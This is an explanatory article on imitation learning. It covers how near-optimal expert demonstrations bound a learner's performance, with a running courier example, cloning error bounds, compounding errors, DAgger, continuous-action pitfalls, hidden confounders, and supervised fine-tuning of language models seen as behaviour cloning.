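# Learning from expert demonstrations when the reward is unknown: what a near-optimal expert does and does not guarantee

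## What is the learner given, and what does it mean to call an expert near-optimal?

Learning from demonstrations, also called imitation learning or apprenticeship learning, is a branch of machine learning in which a program (the learner) acquires a skill from records of an expert performing it. Engineers have applied it to self-driving cars, helicopter flight, robot arms, video games and text generation. The main alternative, reinforcement learning, needs a reward function, which gives a numerical score for each situation and action, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write one. For example, demonstrating good driving is far easier than writing a reward function for it. A good driver weighs speed against safety, comfort and much else, and Abbeel and Ng observe in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that it is difficult to write down exactly how these should trade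 off.

The demonstrations come without scores. To learn more from them than what happened, the learner's designers have to assume something about the expert, usually that they are optimal or close to it.

### A courier and two roads

A courier crosses town every morning, either by a short road past a school, which takes 10 minutes, or by a ring road, which takes 14. The learner watches her during the school holidays and sees her take the ring road one day in ten.

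The usual formal model for such a task is the Markov decision process. An agent in some situation, called a state, picks an action and moves to a new state. The probabilities of reaching each new state, called the transitions, depend only on the old state and the action. The process runs for H steps, called the horizon. The courier makes one choice each morning, so her horizon is 1. A round of forty deliveries would have a long horizon, and a wrong turn early would change which streets she faced later.

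A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, for each situation. The courier's policy is to take the short road with probability 0.9 and the ring road with probability 0.1. A policy's value is the total reward it earns on average, and Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines reinforcement learning as the search for the policy with the highest value. Here the learner never observes the reward. Syed and Schapire, in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, assume only that the reward lies between zero and some fixed maximum. They ask the learner for a policy whose value under that unknown reward is at least as high as the expert's, which is a weaker demand than finding the best policy.

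It helps to split value into two parts. The occupancy of a policy is how often it visits each situation and takes each action there, and, as Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, write it, value is occupancy times reward, summed over everything that can happen:

V(π) = Σ d(s, a) · r(s, a)

where π is the policy, d(s, a) is its occupancy of situation s and action a, and r is the reward. (With several steps, the sum runs over the steps too.) Anyone who watches the courier long enough can estimate d as precisely as they like. No amount of watching gives a reading of r.

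In the simplest version of the problem, the learner has only a fixed set of records. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, describe these as "reward-free" trajectories, which are lists of situations and the actions the expert took in them. The learner cannot try the roads itself or ask the courier what she would do in fog. Other versions allow either experiments or questions, but questions take up the expert's time, and experiments with a car or a helicopter can be dangerous.

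The simplest way to learn from the demonstrations is behaviour cloning, which uses ordinary supervised learning to fit a policy that predicts the expert's action from the situation. Its natural measure of success is the copying error ε, which is how often the learner's action differs from the expert's in situations the expert meets. Neither the method nor the measure involves the reward.

### The gap, and why nobody can read it off the data

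The suboptimality gap Δ is the value of the best possible policy minus the value of the expert's policy. In the notation of Syed and Schapire, with π* for the best policy and πE for the expert's,

Δ = V(π*) − V(πE)

An expert is near-optimal when Δ is small. Suppose only time counts, so the reward for a morning is minus the number of minutes. The best policy always takes the short road and averages 10 minutes. The courier averages 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 14 = 10.4 minutes, so her Δ is 0.4 minutes, and most people would call her near-optimal.

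But Δ is an average over the situations the expert actually meets. A courier who drove perfectly on ninety-nine mornings and lost 40 minutes on the hundredth would also have a Δ of 0.4. Term-time mornings carry no weight because the learner watched her only during the holidays, so her Δ for the holidays is the same however well or badly she drives in term.

Δ also depends on the reward, which nobody has written down. Suppose the courier values the view from the ring road as much as 4 minutes of her time. Then the two roads tie, every policy is optimal, and her Δ is zero. Or suppose that potholes on the short road damage the van by the equivalent of 10 minutes of her time. The short road then counts as 20 minutes against the ring road's 14, her average is 19.4, and her Δ is 5.4, because she takes the worse road nine days in ten. The records are the same in all three cases. The size of Δ also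 depends on the units (her original 0.4 minutes is 24 seconds), which is why Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, fix the scale of the reward before they state any gap.

So more data will not settle whether an expert is near-optimal. Arora and Doshi (2018) face the same problem in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* when they consider how to evaluate a learner. Counting the learner's disagreements with the expert is a poor measure, because one wrong action in a crucial situation can ruin the task. They choose instead the difference in value between the learner's policy and the expert's, but acknowledge that computing it requires the true reward, so it can only be used on test problems where the experimenter already knows that reward.

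Researchers mostly assume that the expert is near-optimal rather than infer it from the data. Kim and colleagues declare an upper bound on each demonstrator's suboptimality gap, and their guarantees hold only if these bounds do not rule out the rewards they are looking for. Lazzati and colleagues assume that the gap lies within a known range. Syed and Schapire argue that if the expert is not near-optimal, "we should question the decision to select her as an expert". That argument seems fair where somebody has measured the expert's performance. For example, a hospital that picks its best surgeon by patient outcomes has observed something close to the reward, even if the learner has not. The argument is much weaker where the expert was chosen by reputation, or where the people who picked her were judging something other than what the learner will later have to do well.

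Foster and colleagues let the expert be any policy, near-optimal or not, and bound only how far the learner falls short of it. The same bound holds for a bad expert, but it then guarantees only a score close to that expert's. Near-optimality makes the expert's score worth matching, and it also tightens some of the bounds for copying.

### Optimal, nearly optimal, noisily rational

Writers on the subject slide between three assumptions about the expert that are not equivalent. Lazzati and colleagues set them out with their sources. Ng and Russell, in 2000, took the expert to be optimal: Δ is exactly zero. Poiani and colleagues, in 2024, took the expert's gap to be no larger than a stated threshold. Ramachandran and Amir, in 2007, took the expert to be noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational, which means that better actions are more likely and worse ones less so, according to a definite formula:

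P(a | s) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, b))

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward from taking action a in situation s and acting optimally from then on, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the actions b available in s. The constant β sets how strongly the expert's choices depend on differences in Q. As β grows without limit, the choices approach perfect optimality, and at β = 0 they are uniformly random (*Human irrationality*, 2021).

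The courier example shows how much these differ. If only time counts, the short road is better by 4 minutes and she picks it nine times as often, so exp(4β) = 9 and β is about 0.55 per minute. With this β, the formula predicts how often she would take each road if the ring road were slower or faster than it is. A cap of 0.4 minutes on her gap predicts much less, because it only limits how often she can take the slower road.

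| Extra time on the ring road | Optimal | Gap of at most 0.4 minutes | Noisily rational, β = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | never takes it | up to 40% of days | 37% of days |
| 4 minutes | never takes it | up to 10% of days | 10% of days |
| 8 minutes | never takes it | up to 5% of days | about 1% of days |

If the reward counts only minutes, a single trip on the ring road shows that the courier is not exactly optimal. A cap on her gap from optimal allows some such trips without restricting their pattern. Noisy rationality assumes that errors become rarer as they lose more reward. This assumption makes it very useful for inferring goals, but it is a much stronger claim about her psychology than the cap. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) points out that when the noisy-rationality formula is applied to whole sequences of actions, each action is independent of the earlier ones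 given the current situation. The formula therefore poorly describes a courier who keeps to the ring road for one whole week in ten, even though her gap is the same as that of a courier who takes it on a random tenth of her trips.

Noisy rationality does not imply a small gap either. At β = 0, the courier would toss a coin each morning, average 12 minutes and have a Δ of 2. In practice, people use the model with β large enough that good actions dominate, so *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* warns that the model may perform poorly for a very suboptimal person. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the model "a form of noisy optimality", which seems about right.

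The formula is still the default. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) reports that it underlies much of reinforcement learning, including the model of human preferences that developers use to train language models on people's comparisons of answers. The paper also derives the formula from axioms. One reason to use it is that adding an irrelevant option does not change the relative odds of the others, but the derivation relies on a strong assumption of this kind and suits cases where the actions really are independent. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes an alternative, widely used in marketing research, in which a person's valuations vary at random and the person picks whichever option then looks best.

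Lazzati and colleagues remark that the same observed policy leads to different estimated rewards under different assumptions about the expert. If an analyst assumes the courier is exactly optimal, the estimated reward must make the two roads equally good. Assuming noisy rationality instead makes the short road better, by an amount that depends on β.

### Scoring well, knowing why, and coping with change

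People use demonstrations for different purposes, and a guarantee for one purpose may be useless for another. The purposes differ because the subject grew out of several fields.

Economists and control theorists wanted to recover the reward. Nobody could measure a consumer's utility directly, so Paul Samuelson's 1938 theory of revealed preference inferred preferences from purchases. In control engineering, Rudolf Kalman's 1964 paper "When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?" examined which costs a given controller could be minimising, a problem now known as inverse optimal control. Stuart Russell brought the problem into machine learning in 1998. Arora and Doshi report that he had in mind models of human and animal behaviour, for which rewards are hard to specify. Two years later he and Andrew Ng published *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, on extracting a reward function from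 "observed, optimal behavior". The task has been called inverse reinforcement learning ever since. Ng and Russell also saw its main difficulty, which is that many reward functions, including one that is zero everywhere, make the same behaviour optimal.

In 2004, Pieter Abbeel and Ng aimed instead for a learner that performs as well as the expert. They still treated the expert as trying to maximise a reward, in their case a weighted sum of known features of the situation, and their algorithm still tried to infer it. But they promised only that the learner's policy would score close to the expert's on the expert's unknown reward, "even though we may never recover" that reward. A learner can therefore match the expert's performance without identifying the reward. For example, a learner that takes the short road nine days in ten averages 10.4 minutes whether or not it has inferred that the expert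 is trying to save time.

A learner can score as well as the expert without behaving like the expert. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mathematics question with millions of valid solutions that differ in method, wording and punctuation. The learner needs to produce only one of them, and doesn't have to match how the expert tends to choose among them.

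The learner may also need to act well when conditions change. Russell's argument for inferring rewards, as Arora and Doshi relay it, was that a reward function transfers better than a policy. A slight change in the environment can make a learned policy unusable, whereas the reward stays the same and the learner can use it to plan again. When term begins in September, children cross the short road at the hour when the courier drives, but a copied policy still sends the van past the school nine days in ten. Someone who knew what the courier cared about could work out the right route. The argument holds only if the learner has recovered the right reward, and not merely one that fits how she drove in the holidays. "Minimise minutes" fits her holiday driving, but in September it would send the van past the school every day.

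### Why fine-tuning a language model belongs here

Supervised fine-tuning is the stage of training in which developers give a language model example answers, written or chosen for their quality, and train the model to reproduce them. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes it as behaviour cloning on expert demonstrations. The training loss uses no score and is the average of −log π(y | x), where x is the prompt, y is the expert's answer and π(y | x) is the probability the model gives to that answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that training raises the probability of each next token (a word or piece of a word) that the expert wrote. After a few thousand examples, the model's output begins to resemble them in format and phrasing.

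There are two ways to match fine-tuning to the courier's setting. Each token can count as an action, and the situation is then the prompt plus everything written so far. The transitions are trivial, since writing a token just adds it to the text, and the horizon is the length of the answer. Joshi and colleagues prefer to treat the entire answer as one action, which makes the horizon 1, as it is for the courier. They argue that fine-tuning is "exactly" the problem of learning from a very good expert whose reward is hidden. The hidden reward is how good an answer is, and if answers are either right or wrong, a policy's value is its accuracy.

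If every question has a right answer, an expert who gets 98 in 100 right has a Δ of 0.02, whether the two errors are harmless slips or dangerous medical advice. Δ covers only the kinds of questions that the developers collected. Joshi and colleagues call a demonstrator optimal when, with probability one over the questions drawn, every answer it might give is among the best available. Such a demonstrator can still give terrible answers to questions that the collection never includes.

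## How close does copying bring the learner to the expert's score?

In the situations the expert meets, a learner can come close to her score without knowing the reward function. Value is occupancy times reward, so a learner with nearly the same occupancy as the expert earns nearly the same reward on average, whatever that function is.

Let R be the most that a trajectory, or complete run of a task, can earn in total, and let zero be the least. The total variation distance between two policies, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of trajectories. With πE for the expert's policy and πA for the learner's (A for "apprentice"),

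|V(πE) − V(πA)| ≤ R · TV(πE, πA)

The courier takes the short road nine days in ten, so a learner that always takes it is at a distance of 0.1 from her. If only minutes count, the short road is 4 minutes faster, and the learner averages 0.4 minutes less than she does. If potholes make the short road count as 20 minutes against the ring road's 14, the learner does 0.6 minutes worse than she does. In both cases, the gap between the learner and the courier is a tenth of the gap between the roads, and no other reward could make that fraction larger.

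The gap between the learner's score and the expert's is easy to estimate when each run has one decision. It is harder to estimate for longer tasks, because the copying error ε counts disagreements in situations the expert reached, but the learner's score depends on the situations its own actions lead to. After one mistake, those may be quite different from the expert's.

### One bound for any expert, another for a good one

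Syed and Schapire worked out what a small ε implies for the score. Their learner is deterministic, the reward at each of the H steps lies between 0 and Rmax, and at every step the learner disagrees with the expert at most a fraction ε of the time, in the situations she meets. For any expert at all,

V(πA) ≥ V(πE) − 2√ε · H² · Rmax

For an expert with suboptimality gap Δ, it is also true that

V(πA) ≥ V(πE) − (4ε · H³ · Rmax + Δ)

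The proof for any expert uses a stand-in policy. For some small number c, a situation is safe if the expert would choose the learner's action there with probability at least 1 − c. In every unsafe situation, the expert and learner disagree more than a fraction c of the time. Since they disagree at most a fraction ε of the time overall, unsafe situations make up at most ε/c of those the expert meets at any step. The stand-in does what the expert does in safe situations, randomness included, and what the learner does in unsafe ones. Over H steps, at most a fraction Hε/c of the expert's runs reach an unsafe situation, and each such run can lose at most H · Rmax. So the stand-in scores at most (ε/c) · H² · Rmax below the expert.

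In every situation the stand-in takes the learner's action with probability at least 1 − c, so it departs from the learner in at most a fraction cH of its runs. The learner's average score is therefore at most c · H² · Rmax below the stand-in's, and the total gap between expert and learner is at most (c + ε/c) · H² · Rmax. This is smallest at c = √ε, which gives the first bound.

For a good expert, Syed and Schapire replace this last comparison. They set c = 1/(2H), so that the stand-in behaves exactly like the learner in at least half of its runs. In the rest, it can do no better than the best policy. Its value is therefore at most the average of the learner's value and the best possible value, so the learner is no further below the stand-in than the stand-in is below the optimum. With this c, the stand-in is within 2ε · H³ · Rmax of the expert, and so within Δ + 2ε · H³ · Rmax of the optimum.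 The learner is therefore at most Δ + 2ε · H³ · Rmax below the stand-in, and adding the stand-in's distance from the expert gives the second bound.

Their example of why optimality helps is an expert who is optimal but in every situation picks at random between two actions. A deterministic learner must disagree with her half the time, so ε is at least 0.5. Yet both actions must be equally good, or she would not be optimal, and the learner loses nothing by always taking the same one. (The theorem doesn't actually cover this case. At ε = 0.5, both bounds are larger than the total reward on offer.)

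For a 10-step task worth up to 1 point per step, an error rate of 0.0001 gives a loss of at most 2 points by the first bound and at most 0.4 + Δ points by the second.

| Copying error ε | Any expert | Optimal expert (Δ = 0) | Expert with Δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 10 | 10 | 10.1 |
| 0.0001 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.000001 | 0.2 | 0.004 | 0.104 |
| 0.00000001 | 0.02 | 0.00004 | 0.10004 |

With Δ = 0, the second bound is smaller than the first only when ε is below 1/(4H²), which is 0.0025 here. At that error rate both bounds equal 10 points, the whole reward, so for an optimal expert the second bound is smaller whenever the first is low enough to be useful. If the expert is near-optimal but not optimal, the second bound includes Δ however accurate the copy is, so the first bound becomes the smaller one once the copy is accurate enough.

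Syed and Schapire conclude that good experts are easier to imitate as well as more worth imitating. Halving the error rate ε halves the part of the second bound that depends on it, whereas halving the first bound requires cutting ε to a quarter. Both bounds are useful only when ε is tiny, though. Over 10 steps, neither guarantees anything for a classifier that agrees with the expert 99.7% of the time.

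### How many examples it takes

Joshi and colleagues state a more modern version for tasks with a single decision, such as giving a whole answer to a question. From a finite list Π of candidate policies, the learner picks the one that makes the demonstrations most probable. This is maximum likelihood, and it amounts to minimising the loss used in supervised fine-tuning. Suppose that the list includes the demonstrator's own policy, that rewards run from 0 to 1, and that there are m examples. Then, except with some small probability δ, the learner's loss relative to the demonstrator is at most

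6 · log(2|Π|/δ) / m for an optimal demonstrator

√(6 · log(2|Π|/δ) / m) for any demonstrator

where |Π| is the number of candidates. With a million candidates and δ = 5%, the numerator is about 105. Ten thousand examples then guarantee a loss of at most about 0.01 if the demonstrator is optimal, and about 0.10 otherwise. Bringing the second figure down to 0.01 would take about a million examples.

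The difference comes from how the two kinds of demonstrator can mislead a learner. Maximum likelihood makes the squared Hellinger distance, Σ(√p − √q)², fall in proportion to 1/m, where p and q are the probabilities that the demonstrator and the learner assign to each possible outcome. For an answer that the demonstrator would never give, p is zero and the term is q, so the distance is at least the learner's total probability of giving such answers. If the demonstrator is optimal, only those answers can make the learner score below the demonstrator.

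A suboptimal demonstrator sometimes chooses worse actions, and the learner can score lower than the demonstrator if it chooses them more often. Learning how often to choose each action takes many demonstrations. After 100 mornings, an estimate of how often the courier takes the ring road is typically off by 3 percentage points, and halving that error takes 400 mornings in total. If she is indifferent between the roads, the error does not lower the learner's score.

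Joshi and colleagues also give a bound that moves between the two rates. Leaving out constants, it is

√(Δ · log(|Π|/δ) / m) + log(|Π|/δ) · log m / m

For an expert who gets 98 answers in 100 right, Δ is 0.02 and its square root is about 0.14, so the slow term is about a seventh of what it would be at Δ = 1. Here Δ multiplies a term that shrinks with more data, whereas in Syed and Schapire's bound it was a fixed addition. A learner can therefore approach the score of any expert on its list as the data grows, and does so faster if the expert is good.

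These figures depend on the list being short. If we count its entries the way Joshi and colleagues count reward functions, the logarithm of its length can be as large as 32N for a network with N parameters of 32 bits each. For a billion parameters, the bound would then require more than a hundred billion examples to guarantee anything. Real networks often learn from far fewer, so the rates are probably a better guide than the absolute numbers.

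### Errors that compound

Suppose the courier makes a round of forty deliveries, each worth one point, and a copy of her takes a wrong turn with probability 0.001 at each. If a wrong turn spoils only one delivery, the copy loses 0.04 points per round on average. If a wrong turn leads into streets that the records never covered, and the copy can't find its way back, it also loses all the remaining deliveries, about twenty on average, which raises the average loss to about 0.8 points per round. Doubling the length of the round doubles both the number of chances to go wrong and the number of deliveries lost each time, so this loss roughly quadruples. Researchers call this compounding errors.

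*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gave the standard bound on how far the learner's score can fall below the expert's. For a deterministic expert and a reward of up to 1 per step, the gap can grow as ε · H², where ε is how often the learner disagrees with the expert in situations the expert encounters, and H is the number of steps. Foster and colleagues note that Ross and Bagnell showed this bound is tight using an environment with only three situations.

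The usual remedy is DAgger, introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). The learner acts, the expert chooses an action for each situation the learner reached, and the learner trains again on all the expert's choices collected so far. This gives the learner examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. The paper tested DAgger on driving in the racing game Super Tux Kart, with a human expert, and on playing Super Mario Bros., with a near-optimal planning program as the expert. DAgger outperformed earlier methods on both.

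Asking the expert questions helps only if the learner can recover from its mistakes. The recoverability constant μ is the most reward the learner can lose through a single wrong action if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. In driving, μ is small if the worst mistake is a missed turning and large if it is driving into a canal. DAgger's loss is at most μ · H · ε, where ε is now the rate at which the learner disagrees with the expert in the situations the learner reaches.

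*On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) compares learners that can question the expert with learners that only have fixed records. With S possible situations and N runs, a learner that questions the expert can keep its expected loss to about μ · S · H / N. Any learner that works from fixed records has a loss of about S · H² / N in the worst case, even when μ is 1. For forty deliveries and μ = 1, the second loss is forty times the first.

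### Counting whole trajectories

Foster and colleagues showed that much of this disadvantage disappears under conditions that are common in practice. Their learner is ordinary cloning by maximum likelihood (they call it log-loss cloning), and they do not assume that the expert is optimal. If the expert is deterministic and the list of candidate policies includes hers, then m demonstrated trajectories keep the loss to at most

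8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / m

The horizon H, the number of steps in a round, does not appear in the bound. If the total reward for a round is at most 1, for example one point for finishing it, longer rounds need no more demonstrations, provided the list of candidates does not grow. If every step can earn a point, the maximum total reward R equals H, and the loss grows in proportion to H instead of H².

This bound comes from counting runs instead of steps. Let ρ be the fraction of runs in which the learner and the expert disagree at least once. They are in the same situations until they first disagree, so ρ is the same whichever of them chooses the actions, and any difference between the situations they reach afterward does not affect it. The learner loses at most R in a run with a disagreement, so its average loss per run is at most R · ρ. Each demonstration has a good chance of contradicting a candidate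 policy with a large ρ, so m demonstrations will probably eliminate every candidate whose ρ is much larger than log|Π| / m.

Ross and Bagnell's bound is still correct for a given error per step. With an error rate of 0.001 over forty steps, ρ, the fraction of runs containing a mistake, can be anywhere from 0.001, if the mistakes all fall in the same few runs, to 0.04, if each falls in a different run. The older analysis combined the worst case for how errors are spread across runs with the worst case for how fast the error rate falls with more data. Foster and colleagues found that the two need not occur together.

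Their result also does not contradict that of Rajaraman and colleagues, whose hard cases let the expert follow a separate rule at every step. The learner then has to learn forty rules from each set of rounds. A driver who uses the same rule at every delivery is easier to copy, and Rajaraman and colleagues had already found a loss proportional to H for one simple class of such experts. Nearly all practical systems, including the networks that generate text, share their parameters across steps in this way. Foster and colleagues proved that, for these systems, asking the expert questions cannot improve the general dependence on the horizon, even when mistakes are recoverable.

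An expert who acts at random is harder to copy. The loss then falls only as √(σ² / m), where σ² measures how much her random choices affect her own score. It is the average squared difference between her expected score before and after she picks an action, summed over all steps. If only minutes count, the courier's σ² is 0.9 × 0.4² + 0.1 × 3.6² = 1.44. In the worst case, with a point available at every step, the number of demonstrations needed grows as H² again. For an optimal expert σ² is zero, however unpredictable she is, because she randomises only between equally good actions. The method therefore works even with a bad expert, but it needs fewer demonstrations from a good one.

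Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on Walker2d, in which a simulated stick figure learns to walk by controlling its joints, and on the Atari game Beamrider. In both, the expert was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, and the learner was a new network of the same design. They varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps and scaled the rewards so that the expert always averaged about 1. The learner's shortfall was largely independent of the horizon in Walker2d and shrank slightly as the horizon grew in Beamrider, perhaps because longer runs contain more examples. In a third test, a small language model had to close a string of brackets in the right order, and its shortfall grew with the string's length. Foster and colleagues attribute this to longer strings needing a more complicated expert, and the size of the expert network's weights also grew with length.

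Inferring a reward and then acting on it can be the same calculation as copying the expert, in which case it is no more efficient. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows this for a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning that assumes a noisily rational expert. When the transitions are deterministic, as in text generation, fitting a reward by this method gives the same answer as maximum likelihood over the policies that the candidate rewards would produce.

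### Actions on a continuous scale

All this depends on the learner being able to match the expert's actions exactly. A language model can do this because it chooses from a finite list of tokens, but a robot that sets a steering angle will always be slightly off. If the expert steers at 10 degrees and the learner at 10.01, they disagree on every step of every run, and the total variation distance between them is 1, the maximum.

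*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that small errors in copying an expert's actions can lead to large errors in execution, even in stable systems. In the paper's examples, the effects of any disturbance die away exponentially fast, both when the machine runs by itself and when the expert controls it, and the expert's policy is smooth and deterministic. If the learner's policy is also smooth and deterministic, its error in execution can still exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps.

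In the proof, the learner has one of two possible machines, each with its own expert, and too little data to tell which. Each expert keeps her own machine steady but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe on both machines but would copy either expert poorly. A learner that copies well therefore destabilises one of the machines, and small errors then grow at every step. If the machine can be unstable by itself, the problem is worse, and no method that sees only the expert's runs can avoid it in general.

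These are worst cases. In Walker2d, where the joints also move on a continuous scale, the copies did not get worse as the horizon grew. But the result helps explain some common practices in robotics. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues analyse two of them in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025). In action chunking, the robot carries out a short sequence of actions without taking new observations. When disturbances die away on their own, this prevents errors from growing exponentially, because the robot has fewer chances to react badly to its own mistakes. Engineers also add random noise to the expert's actions during some of the demonstrations, so that the recordings show her correcting course.

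Noise helps because a near-optimal expert rarely strays, so her demonstrations contain little about how to recover, less than those of a slightly clumsy expert. Zhang and colleagues prove that fixed random noise is enough, and that the learner doesn't need to query the expert repeatedly. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, this approach did about as well as more elaborate interactive methods, and on a simulated humanoid it was more reliable than DAgger.

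### When it still helps to ask

If asking the expert does not improve the dependence on the horizon, something else must explain why it has succeeded in practice. Foster and colleagues suggest an explanation with a two-step example, in which the expert's behaviour is extremely complicated at the first step and simple at the second. A learner with fixed records has to copy the first step well, but a learner that can ask questions may get it wrong and find out how to recover at the second. They concede that the example is somewhat contrived.

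Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, make a broader case for the same explanation. They consider learners that cannot represent the expert's policy, as often happens when developers train a small model to imitate a large one. Their algorithm, OVI, queries the expert during the learner's own runs. It only has to represent the total reward that would follow each action if the expert took over afterwards, which can be far simpler than representing which action the expert picks. They also prove that this requires interaction. A learner with only fixed records may need demonstrations in proportion to the number of possible situations, even with two steps and only two candidates for those reward totals.

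In the experiments, the expert was a network with 64 units in each of two layers, and the learners had between 2 and 64. On four simulated control tasks, cloning and DAgger both did well when the learner was as wide as the expert. Both got worse as the learner shrank, while OVI still performed well at the smallest size. DAgger also queries the expert, so queries alone don't explain OVI's advantage. OVI did better because it combined queries with an easier target than the expert's exact behaviour.

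Practice helps less when the learner cannot question an expert. Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, study a learner that can act in the environment but sees no rewards. It can learn the transitions by itself, so the demonstrations only have to narrow down the reward. It therefore needs fewer demonstrations if there are fewer candidate rewards than candidate policies. Li and colleagues also prove that practice cannot change how the number of demonstrations depends on accuracy. If the expert's random choices affect her score, halving the loss still takes about four times as many demonstrations.

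### What the guarantees assume

All these bounds compare two policies in the same environment. The probability of a trajectory depends on the starting situation, the transitions and the policy, and the comparison works because only the policy differs between the expert and the learner. Even a perfect copy of the courier's driving in August has no guarantee for September, because the starting situations or transitions may have changed.

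The learner must also have access to the information the expert uses. If a courier chooses her road based on traffic reports, a learner that doesn't receive those reports can't represent her rule, no matter how many demonstrations it sees.

Finally, the learner has to be able to represent the expert's policy. Foster and colleagues ensured this in their main experiments by giving the learner the same kind of network as the expert, but nobody can ensure it when the expert is human. The resulting loss depends on how we measure the gap between the expert's policy and the best one the learner can represent. If the two policies are close over whole trajectories, in a suitably strict sense, cloning by maximum likelihood adds a loss proportional to R times the remaining difference, with no factor of H. If we know only that the best available policy errs at some rate per step, a learner that simply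 minimises its number of disagreements with the expert can lose up to about R · H times that rate. For the forty deliveries and a rate of 0.001, that is up to about 1.6 points a round, and further demonstrations do not reduce it.

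## When does a faithful copy of a good expert fail?

A learner can predict a good expert's actions very accurately and still do the job badly. It may lack information the expert used, get into situations that a skilled expert never demonstrates, or inherit limits that apply only to the expert. Learning from a better expert usually would not fix these problems and would sometimes make them worse.

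### The expert sees more than the learner

Suppose the courier listens to the radio before she leaves. One day in ten, she hears that the short road is blocked, which would make that route take 40 minutes. On those days she drives the ring road, which still takes 14 minutes, and on all others she drives the short road in 10. Her average is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 14 = 10.4 minutes. If only time counts, no policy does better, so her suboptimality gap Δ is zero.

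The learner has no radio. Its records are the same as before and show the courier taking the ring road on a tenth of days for no visible reason, so a clone takes the ring road on a random tenth of days. When the clone takes the short road, it is blocked one time in ten, and those trips average 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 40 = 13 minutes. Its overall average is 0.9 × 13 + 0.1 × 14 = 13.1 minutes, which is worse than always taking the short road (13.0). The clone averages 2.7 minutes more than the courier, of which 2.6 come from having no radio and 0.1 from copying the courier's choice without knowing the reason for it.

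The clone takes each road as often as the courier does, so the total variation distance between their choices of road is zero. But when the state of the short road is included, the distance is 0.18, because the clone drives into the blockage on 9% of days and takes the ring road unnecessarily on another 9%. The bound on the learner's loss still holds with the larger distance, but nobody could calculate that distance from the records.

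An observer without a radio would think the courier made a mistake on the days she took the ring road. In the records the short road always takes 10 minutes, because she never drives it when it is blocked. The observer would therefore estimate her Δ as 0.4 minutes and fit the noisy-rationality formula with β = 0.55, even though she made no errors. If the observer then always took the short road to avoid these supposed errors, the trips would average 13 minutes instead of the expected 10.

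A smaller Δ cannot help here, since it is already zero. A worse expert would even produce a slightly better clone. A courier who ignored the radio and always took the short road would have a Δ of 2.6 minutes, but her clone would average 13.0 minutes, which is faster than the clone of the better courier.

The loss can be much larger when the expert acts on something the recordings leave out. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) considers drone recordings of highway traffic. Drivers respond to the tail light of the car in front, but the drone's camera does not capture the light. In a simple model where the light is on half the time and each case has one right response, the driver always scores 1, while a clone that perfectly matches her behaviour given what the camera records scores 0.5 on average.

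Inferring a reward instead of copying the expert doesn't solve this. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) applies inverse reinforcement learning to a similar tail-light example. This method has to estimate from the records how well each action turns out. Every recorded action turned out well because the driver chose it to suit the light. The standard calculation therefore predicts that any policy will score as well as the driver, but every policy that cannot see the light scores half as much.

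### When a hidden cause does no harm

Causal imitation learning studies when a learner can match the expert's score despite hidden causes. Zhang and colleagues start from a causal diagram, which has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. If the learner sees everything that influences the expert's choice, apart from independent chance, cloning matches her score. Otherwise, the learner needs a set of inputs such that, once they are known, her action carries no information about the reward except through its own effects.

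The radio violates this condition. When the courier takes the ring road, the short road is blocked, and her choice is the learner's only evidence of that. If she had chosen the road by tossing a coin, the learner would not need the coin, because the toss is unrelated to the traffic. The learner would also not need the radio if a sign at the depot gate showed whether the short road was open.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the condition is both necessary and sufficient for a learner that knows only the diagram. A learner that also uses the measured probabilities can sometimes succeed when the condition fails. It looks for a recorded quantity that carries all of the action's influence on the reward, then picks a policy that gives this quantity the same distribution as in the expert's runs. In the courier example, this quantity could be journey time, but without the radio no policy reproduces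 the courier's mixture of 10-minute and 14-minute trips.

Giving the learner every available input can make the copy worse. In one of Zhang and colleagues' highway tests, the driver bases her speed on the speed of the car in front and on its tail light, which the learner cannot see. The learner can see whether a car on the left is braking, which depends partly on that tail light and partly on the weather. The weather also affects the reward. The driver ignores the car on the left. If a clone uses that car as a clue to the tail light, the weather affects the clone's speed, although it never affected the driver's. Zhang and colleagues measured the distance between the learner's distribution of rewards and the driver's. It was 0.0018 for a learner that used only the speed of the car in front, and 0.2937 for a clone that also used the car on the left.

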